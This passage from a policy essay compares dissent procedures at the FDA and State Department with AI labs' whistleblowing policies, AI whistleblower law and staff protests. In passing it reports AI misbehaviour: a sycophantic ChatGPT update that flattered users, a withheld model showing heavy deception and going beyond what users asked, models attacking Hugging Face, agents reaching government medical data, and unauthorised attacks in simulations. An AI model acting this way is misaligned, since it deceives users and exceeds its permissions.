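Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal disease in which boys' muscles waste away because they make almost none of the protein dystrophin. In 2016 the FDA had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a Sarepta drug meant to restore some of it. The main study had only 12 patients. The FDA can grant accelerated approval if a laboratory measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, provided the company later confirms the benefit. A wrong decision could deny dying children an effective drug or leave them spending their remaining years on a useless one.

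In April a committee of outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not meet this standard. The FDA then asked Sarepta for more measurements, which showed that average dystrophin in 12 patients from another trial had risen from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the normal level after 48 weeks. Ellis Unger, who headed the office reviewing the drug, thought the increase was far too small to help anyone. Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, thought even a small increase was reasonably likely to help, and in July she decided to approve eteplirsen over the reviewers' objections.

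Unger appealed within days. A board under Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, examined the dispute and reported in August. Borio agreed with Unger that the evidence did not justify approval. The board also reported that Woodcock had been closely involved from early on, and that she had told the reviewers she intended to approve the drug when they had not yet finished their written reviews. It described her concern that Sarepta would run out of money for research if the FDA rejected the drug. In September the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgement and let the decision stand. The FDA approved the drug three days later and published the memos from both sides.

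By its components, this is one of the fairest procedures in this section. The reviewers had a say before the decision, the agency gathered more evidence, the decider gave detailed reasons, and a separate board heard an appeal. Harrison, comparing the FDA with the NRC, noted that FDA rules require a decider who rejects a recommendation to explain why in writing. Unger remained unpersuaded and appealed as far as the system allowed. Unger then stayed at the FDA for several years, which shows compliance but not agreement. Ronald Farkas, a team leader who had also criticised the evidence, left the agency the same month.

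The reviewers could reasonably object to the procedure as well as the result, since Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind early. But Unger's main objection was scientific, and it is hard to see how a more patient hearing would have made the 0.44 per cent figure convincing.

Later evidence has supported the reviewers more than Woodcock. The European Medicines Agency refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. Sarepta missed the original 2021 deadline for reporting a trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit. Some comparisons with untreated patients from other studies suggest that the drug slows the disease, but the groups may have differed in other ways. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that two closely related drugs, which the FDA had also approved because they raised dystrophin, had missed the main goal of a placebo-controlled trial. This does not prove that eteplirsen fails, because eteplirsen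 acts on a different part of the gene.

### The State Department's promise to reply

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American employees can use it to send a message about an important foreign policy question to the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff. The staff must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally reply in full within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals. They also require everyone involved to keep the message private, and they provide no panel, hearing or appeal.

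Leaks made the best-known messages public. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but the policy did not change. In January 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that they should get with the programme or leave. The official rule against reprisals was still in force, but it probably reassured few people at the time.

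In another message, sent on 13 July 2021, twenty-three employees at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read it, and the department said it was already working on some of what they proposed. Kabul fell on 15 August, earlier than even the dissenters had feared. When a congressional committee later demanded the message, Blinken resisted, arguing that staff would stop writing candidly if Congress could read their messages. The committee threatened to hold him in contempt before the department let members see a version without the signatories' names.

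Many officials also kept their doubts about the war in Afghanistan from the public. *Stifling Dissent*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes confidential interviews with more than 400 people involved in the war. In them, top diplomats and military officers told a government inspector that they had profound doubts about its goals and whether victory was possible. They may have said the same to their superiors, but a right to send a message and receive a reply evidently did not make those doubts public during the war.

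### When dissenters accepted defeat and when they won

Dissenters seem to have accepted defeat most readily when the decision addressed part of their concern. Scolese and O'Connor let Discovery fly because its crew had somewhere to shelter. The NRC's satisfied filers had an independent panel and could suggest its members, which may have reassured those who lost. Unger still disagreed with Woodcock after written reasons and an appeal. This fits Skitka's experiments, in which procedure mattered less to people who were sure of the right answer.

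Decisions changed when the people in favour of going ahead had to make their case and the dissenters had some authority of their own. Starliner is the clearest example, although having a spare spacecraft made that decision easier. A reply from the Policy Planning Staff gives a dissenter neither advantage, and a DPO begins after the agency has decided. A handful of famous disputes cannot show how often any of these channels works, because objections that improve a draft leave little trace. Harrison made this point about the NRC, where staff settle most disagreements in conversation and nobody counts them.

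All four agencies also answer to outsiders, much more than a private AI company does. An independent board uncovered the missing photographs of Columbia, and federal law makes the FDA publish internal disagreements about the drugs it approves. The NRC's unflattering survey of non-concurrence filers became public only after Senator Edward Markey cited it at a hearing. Lochbaum obtained the reprisal study through the Freedom of Information Act, and the NRC later had to report to Congress on what it was doing about the findings. NRC staff also went to outsiders directly. Lochbaum joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1996, and in every year but one after that, he heard from more NRC staff than workers at all the country's nuclear plants combined.

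## What can staff at AI labs do when they disagree?

An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who thinks the agency has misjudged a risk can demand a written ruling, even if nobody broke a rule. No leading AI lab has published a comparable procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies for raising concerns, but these help someone who can point to a breach more than someone who thinks the lab followed its rules and reached the wrong answer. Whistleblower law has mostly had the same limit, although newer laws and bills go further.

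### Two kinds of concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised on 12 January 2026, covers employees, contractors and interns (OpenAI, 2026). It separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society, for instance because its safeguards are too weak or pre-launch testing had gaps.

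A report of misconduct normally leads to an investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest. They collect documents, interview the people involved and try to find out whether anyone broke a law or policy. They then agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days and hear when the matter is resolved.

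OpenAI expects staff to raise most AI safety concerns in ordinary meetings about research and launches. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or has tried it without success, can go to the Compliance team directly or through a hotline called the Integrity Line. Compliance consults people who know the subject and asks whether "the right decision makers" are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

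Staff who dispute a judgement about risk are therefore not guaranteed a ruling on it. Compliance checks who made the decision and what they knew, but not whether they were right, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Suppose a researcher and the SAG have seen the same evidence, but the researcher puts the chance that a model will help someone cause mass deaths at 2 per cent and the SAG puts it at 0.01 per cent. Compliance could find that the right people had the evidence and close the case without anyone re-examining either estimate. The review would be much more useful to a researcher whose test results had never reached the SAG, because Compliance could pass the results on.

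OpenAI warns staff that good-faith disagreements may not be resolved to their complete satisfaction. It asks those who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and held a meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This explicit appeal to procedural fairness is sensible advice for most workplace decisions. But by OpenAI's own test, someone who thinks the reasoning was unsound has a legitimate complaint, and the review doesn't require anyone to examine that reasoning.

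The line between AI safety concerns and misconduct is also unclear when OpenAI breaches its own safety framework. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern, and counts breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if they are intentional. An executive who misread the framework in good faith would therefore face the lighter review. However, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish under it, and OpenAI treats any violation of law as misconduct. The same mistake could therefore fall into either category, and the policy does not make clear who decides.

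### Anonymity, answers and reprisals

Staff can use the Integrity Line anonymously and still exchange messages with Compliance. OpenAI states that it cannot see the technical data that might identify them, but colleagues could still recognise a reporter by their argument. If one person on a team of six objects to a release on Monday and an anonymous report makes the same objection on Tuesday, it will be easy to guess who wrote the report.

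The deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving updates appear only in OpenAI's misconduct procedure. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, and more generally to communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate". It does not promise to give reasons, which is a serious omission if Folger was right that unexplained decisions cause resentment.

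OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If someone at OpenAI objected and then received a poor appraisal, as many objectors at the NRC said they had, the outcome would depend on whether the manager's criticism was honest, which is hard to prove either way. OpenAI also promises to protect people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but does not promise the same to an engineer who refuses to work on a release because they think it is too dangerous.

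Staff may go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. They have much less freedom to talk to journalists, because the policy lists media leaks as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) adds in a separate summary that current and former employees may reveal trade secrets only in legally protected disclosures. The distinction between raising a concern and mishandling information was at issue when OpenAI dismissed three workers in October 2026. The workers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

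### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI (2024) published a three-page version that October, after a scandal over its exit agreements. The only AI safety concerns it listed were violations of law or policy. A complaint about a launch counted as a concern about a "business or policy" decision, which OpenAI referred to the team responsible for the subject. A researcher's objection to a launch could therefore go back to the people launching the product. The 2026 policy improves on this by letting Compliance escalate the objection beyond that team, as far as a board committee that can delay a release.

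In 2024 OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. That protection seems to be gone, since the main text of the 2026 policy contains no such ban. OpenAI also dropped a request that people not investigate their concerns themselves, a request that made little sense for researchers whose job is to investigate models.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had reviewed the 2024 policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version at least partly meets 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI welcomes the deadlines, although they don't apply to safety concerns. It found no appeal for people who disagree with an outcome, no way to take the matter directly to the Safety and Security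 Committee, and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from executives. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already been revising the policy, so the recommendations may have had little influence on the changes.

### Anthropic's policy on breaking its own rules

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is public, mostly because they date from different months. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public policy, but noted that Anthropic planned to share more. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reported the publication on 18 December. Anthropic issued an updated version to staff in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). AIWI's comparison page, *AI Companies*, still marked the policy as not public in June 2026, which contradicts AIWI's own announcement and is probably an oversight.

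AIWI calls the policy partial because it covers only suspected non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, the hotline provider. In the December version, reports went to Jared Kaplan, who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan's own conduct. The February update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help staff who are unsure whether they have enough evidence to report, which was one of the reasons federal employees did not report.

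The Responsible Scaling Officer is well placed to recognise a breach, because few people know the policy better. But under the 2025 framework the officer also helped to approve models. If a staff member reported that Anthropic had approved a model without a required test, the report might go to someone who had approved it. The staff member could send the report to the president instead, but only by treating a possible mistake as a personal accusation against the officer.

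Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework has relied on Risk Reports, in which the company quantifies the risk from its models. Anthropic's published reporting policy covers non-compliance, so it does not cover a researcher's objection that the company completed every required step but arrived at an absurdly low number. In answers to the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policy also covered credible safety concerns when no specific rule had been broken. The researcher may therefore have an internal route, but outsiders cannot tell whether using it leads to a decision.

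An April 2026 change to the framework comes closer to providing an independent opinion on a disputed estimate. Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps to choose the company's board, to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Such a review would cover the kind of judgement that the reporting policy leaves out. But the power belongs to the trust, so a dissenter would need the trust to hear about the objection and take it seriously.

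### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American labs reveal less. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public and pointed to Google's general code of conduct. The institute disagreed because the code lists places to raise concerns and forbids retaliation but does not set out a full whistleblowing procedure. Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the institute could not find in public. Elon Musk's xAI said that its staff could warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, and gave some further details in the survey.

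Google DeepMind's survey answers describe a stronger system than the one OpenAI has published. Google DeepMind promised to acknowledge reports within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the reporter could escalate the matter inside the company or go to a regulator. xAI had no deadlines, and its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each said their policies covered misleading statements about what their AI can do, but OpenAI did not select that option in the survey.

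These answers are hard to check. All four companies that answered this part of the survey claimed that the staff who handle whistleblowing reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval, although the companies differed widely on almost everything else. They also know that the institute will score them on their answers. Google DeepMind could settle the matter by publishing the policy.

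None of the six companies on AIWI's comparison page publishes data on internal reports, such as how many it receives, how many lead to changes, or how many staff leave after making one. These figures would matter more to a dissenter than the wording of a policy. AIWI also found in interviews that many current and former insiders did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives no sign that its respondents were a representative sample, and people with grievances were probably more likely to take part.

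AIWI also warns that reporting internally may be dangerous. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's financial regulator, in which 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. But 75 per cent of people with successful SEC cases had also reported internally first, so the 95 per cent figure mostly reflects how common it is for whistleblowers to do so. A firmer reason for caution is the US Supreme Court's ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial misconduct, protects people from retaliation only if they have also reported to the SEC.

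### What the law covers

Company policies are promises, and an American employer can often dismiss staff without giving a reason. An employee punished for objecting may therefore depend on whistleblower law, which varies by place.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, general law | Employees | A suspected violation of law |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
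| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a working relationship | A suspected breach of EU law in the areas it covers |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | People who work on AI | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |

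California's SB 53 matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their staff are in the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a powerful model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape its developer's or user's control.

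A covered employee can report such a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need only "reasonable cause" to believe the danger exists, so they can still be protected if they are wrong. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, explains that once an employee shows that reporting the danger contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway.

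Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for these employees. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and what it has done in response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing.

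This channel gives some dissenters more than OpenAI's written policy does. A researcher who sincerely believes that a release could kill hundreds of people through a biological weapon can use the channel without claiming that anyone broke a rule. Compliance may decide that the right people made the decision, but the directors should still learn of the objection. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy contained no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI has to provide them anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy would not know to expect them.

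SB 53 also makes some broken promises illegal. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. An employee whose job doesn't cover critical safety incidents can report either violation to the authorities under California's general whistleblower law. But reporting noncompliance only works if the framework is specific enough to show a breach. OpenAI's framework requires it to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and a researcher can disagree with an executive about whether it has done so without being able to show a breach. The rule on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so it doesn't reach most honest disagreements about risk.

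New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so staff in New York will be able to report more kinds of violation under the state's general whistleblower law. That law already protects staff who report serious dangers, even when no rule has been broken, and LawAI notes that it can apply to significant harm to a single person. A researcher at a lab's New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who gives the same warning.

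The EU's directive requires a suspected breach of law, but the EU's AI Act gives staff broad grounds for alleging one, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Someone who thinks a lab's safeguards are plainly inadequate could argue that it has failed in this duty. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that in November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns under the Act. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, which OpenAI sets out in an appendix to its policy. They include cases where earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action in time, and cases of imminent or obvious danger to the public. It is doubtful how much this would help an employee in California.

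### A federal law that has not passed

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people across the United States who report a "substantial and specific" danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest proposal so far. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify, covers reports inside and outside the company, and would stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, extended to contractors. Neither version had become law when the article appeared in late August. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

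Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An employee who had foreseen the attack and warned the government might not have been protected. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own, but this employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Grassley's bill would have protected them for warning of a smaller danger, as long as it was substantial and specific.

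Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House proposal to override state AI laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would also override them. If Congress overrode all of SB 53 without passing equivalent protections, staff in California would lose both the anonymous channel and the right to warn about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

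### Who is still unprotected

California's whistleblower laws do not protect contractors, whom labs often hire to attack models in search of weaknesses. LawAI adds that it is unclear which employees SB 53 covers. A broad reading would include most people who work on safety or information security, while a narrow one might include only the few who deal directly with catastrophic risks. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may have to go to court to learn whether the law covers them. An employee can also use the internal channel in good faith but lack the "reasonable cause" that the ban on retaliation requires. If the company then discovered who they were and punished them, they might have no claim under SB 53.

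Many harms also fall outside SB 53. The law may not cover a model that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, and it doesn't cover one that helps a human carry out a cyberattack, however large. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, doubts that even a law covering dangers to public health would clearly include risks from AI persuasion. OpenAI's framework no longer tracks persuasion, so an employee worried about mass manipulation can't rely on a threshold in the framework or on a clear law.

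California can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The greater threat is probably a lawsuit, in which an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. But a lawsuit comes after the employee has lost a job or promotion, and often long after the release they objected to.

Even a fully protected report may not lead to a ruling on the risk. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act if no law was broken, that the state's emergency office lacks clear powers to make companies change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A researcher in San Francisco could follow every procedure, keep their job and never learn whether anyone with authority agreed. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission enforces the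 AI Act's rules on the most capable models and can fine their developers.

### How the published policies score

The table applies Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure, plus voice, to the two published policies. It scores OpenAI's two procedures separately because their commitments are very different. The scores are based on written commitments, and Anthropic's are less certain because its unpublished policies may fill some of the gaps.

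| Criterion | OpenAI, alleged misconduct | OpenAI, disputed judgement about risk | Anthropic, alleged breach of its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Good: set steps and deadlines | Weak: no deadlines, and Compliance chooses the next step | Partial: one defined subject and a named recipient |
| Bias suppression | Partial: a check for conflicts of interest, but a manager helps settle the outcome | Weak: the concern may return to the leaders who made the decision | Partial: reports about the responsible officer go to the president, but other reports go to someone who helps approve models |
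| Accuracy | Good: investigators examine documents and interview people | Partial: experts check that deciders had enough information, not that they were right | Partial: a well-informed recipient, and by Anthropic's account the power to hire outside experts |
| Correctability | Weak: no appeal | Partial: a board committee may hear the concern, but the reporter cannot insist on it | Partial: Anthropic promises internal and external reviews of compliance with the reporting policy |
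| Representation | Partial: contractors can report | Partial: staff can raise harm to society, but outsiders have no part | Partial: research partners can apparently report too |
| Ethicality | Partial: a ban on retaliation, but no longer one on unmasking anonymous reporters | Partial: the same | Good: a ban on retaliation, with penalties for breaking it |
| Voice | Weak: reports usually follow the event | Partial: OpenAI encourages debate before a decision but guarantees no hearing | Weak: staff can ask about possible breaches, but not contest a judgement that complies with the framework |

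## When lab staff objected, was it to the procedure or to the decision?

Since 2024, staff at the leading AI labs have resigned in protest, signed open letters and complained to reporters. If they objected mainly to how their companies made decisions, a fairer safety review might have kept the support of many of them. It would have done less for people who thought a decision was wrong, and probably nothing for those who thought no company should be building the technology this way.

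One way to tell these objections apart is to ask what would have satisfied the dissenter. Someone who objects to the decision would be content if the same people had decided the other way by the same procedure, while someone who objects to the procedure would complain even about a decision they liked. Someone who objects to the whole enterprise would not be satisfied by a different decision or a better procedure. Most dissenters explained themselves in a short post or an interview, and some had several complaints, so sorting their objections takes some guesswork.

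### Jan Leike and the missing computing power

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, which Jan Leike led with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

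Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*).

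Leike had more voice than almost anyone at OpenAI, since he ran a team and argued with the leadership directly, but he lacked influence over how the company spent its money and computing power. A different decision about resources might well have kept him, so his objection was mostly to decisions, though it was also partly procedural. Fortune reported later that month, from unnamed sources, that the team never received anything like the promised fifth. If so, OpenAI had broken a public commitment, which violates the principle of consistency regardless of the merits of the team's research. Sam Altman told Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

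### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to put more of the company's effort into safety, and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. He also complained that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI approved the test.

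OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the practice back to 2017. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 to $2 million, or roughly 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company but wasn't yet sure what he would say.

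He mentioned this in an online comment on 11 May, and six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. The next day Altman announced that the company would not take back anyone's vested shares. He said he had not known about the clause that allowed it to do so, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved the clause. OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its standard agreement and released most former staff from it. That July, Anthropic said it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements and would not enforce the old ones.

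In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI's agreement made people choose between exit and voice, because anyone who wanted to keep their shares after leaving had to agree not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo's objection to the agreement was therefore procedural, even though he resigned because he had lost confidence in the company's leaders. OpenAI could fix the agreement quickly and easily, and did so after the press reported on it.

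### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in The Hill). They asked the labs to stop banning criticism, set up anonymous reporting processes, support open debate, and not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks.

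This is the clearest procedural objection. The signatories described dangers as serious as human extinction, but they didn't ask any company to delay a model. They wanted staff to be able to raise these dangers with someone outside the management chain.

OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a new board committee on safety. The hotline had opened about two months earlier, according to AIWI, but it didn't address the signatories' main point because reports still went to the company. The letter may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish its policy on raising concerns that October, and to the whistleblower laws that followed. The scandal over the exit agreements also contributed, and their effects are hard to separate.

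The four signatories then working at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name, and he still leads a research team there. His example is encouraging, though a letter aimed mostly at OpenAI was presumably safer for someone at another lab to sign.

### A rushed test and an ignored hunch

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers, which they had about a week to complete, because the company's leaders had already set a May launch date. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said they were adequate but conceded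 that this was not the best way to do them.

The staff complained that the company had committed to an answer before it had the evidence. They did not claim that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release, and no catastrophe followed. A week may have been enough for GPT-4o, but committing to an answer in advance would be much more dangerous with a stronger model. The staff spoke to the newspaper anonymously, so it is unknown whether they first complained through a formal channel.

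The dispute over a ChatGPT update in April 2025 was different. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and rash plans. Some expert testers had reported before the release that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements looked good and a sample of users had liked the new version. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, published an unusually frank explanation, and later called the release the wrong decision.

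These testers had voice, but OpenAI released the update despite their warning because the warning was only an impression, while the case for release was backed by data. The engineers who suspected damage to the shuttle Columbia had a similar problem, with far worse consequences. After the update's release, OpenAI promised to let concerns of this kind block a launch even when the measurements look good. This is the best example of a lab admitting that its testers were right and changing its rules as a result, although the account comes entirely from OpenAI, and the testers may not have asked it to hold the update back.

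### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking first.

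The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the technology sound powerful, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

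There is no public evidence that staff objections influenced the decision. OpenAI attributed it to test results, and nobody has described an employee having to persuade a reluctant executive to withhold the model. At least one senior person involved, Jain, was publicly worried about the pace of AI development and had signed the July petition on it, but several of the company's other leaders were publicly worried too.

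OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and its agents had since gained access to medical data held by the Australian government. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Staff may still have had a great deal of influence, because someone had to design the tests, run them and report a result the company did not want. When leaders accept such a result, the people who produced it never become dissenters. Any dissenters would have been colleagues who thought the model was fit to release, and they would have had little to gain from saying so in public.

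### An insider who blamed the culture

Five days after OpenAI withheld the model, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had left the company. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years there, so he knew the review process well. He argued that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken".

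Robinson wants labs to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, which have overlapping safeguards so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He doesn't think new rules alone would achieve this. His complaint is about procedure in a broad sense, since it concerns how a company finds out whether its models are dangerous. But giving him a better hearing probably wouldn't have addressed it, because he was already writing the reports and was objecting that everyone involved, including him, had too little time.

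By then OpenAI had withheld a model, stopped training its most advanced ones and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. Robinson presumably welcomed these steps but still thought the company was working in the wrong way, as we would expect if he objected to the procedure. However, he may have decided to leave before OpenAI did any of this.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (720 The Voice, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026). This claim is about results, so someone who thinks the company has been moving too fast to know whether it can manage its models has no reason to be reassured by it.

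### A petition that the executives signed

In July 2026, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that press reports often describe as a call to slow AI down. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a July letter with more than 1,300 signatories. This is the same letter, since the programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. Reports from its first days give lower figures because people were still signing.

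The signatories asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI systems do much of the research themselves. This would let the world slow down later if it had to, but the letter didn't ask for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this careful wording explains why so many people could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording played down the danger.

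The letter may not count as dissent, because staff were asking the government for something their bosses said they wanted too. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

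The signatories disagreed widely in the comments they left. The copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names and 70 comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people "insane and suicidal". Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". A safety review could perhaps persuade Hadfield that a particular release was fine, but it could do very little to address Edwards-Appell's objection to the attempt itself.

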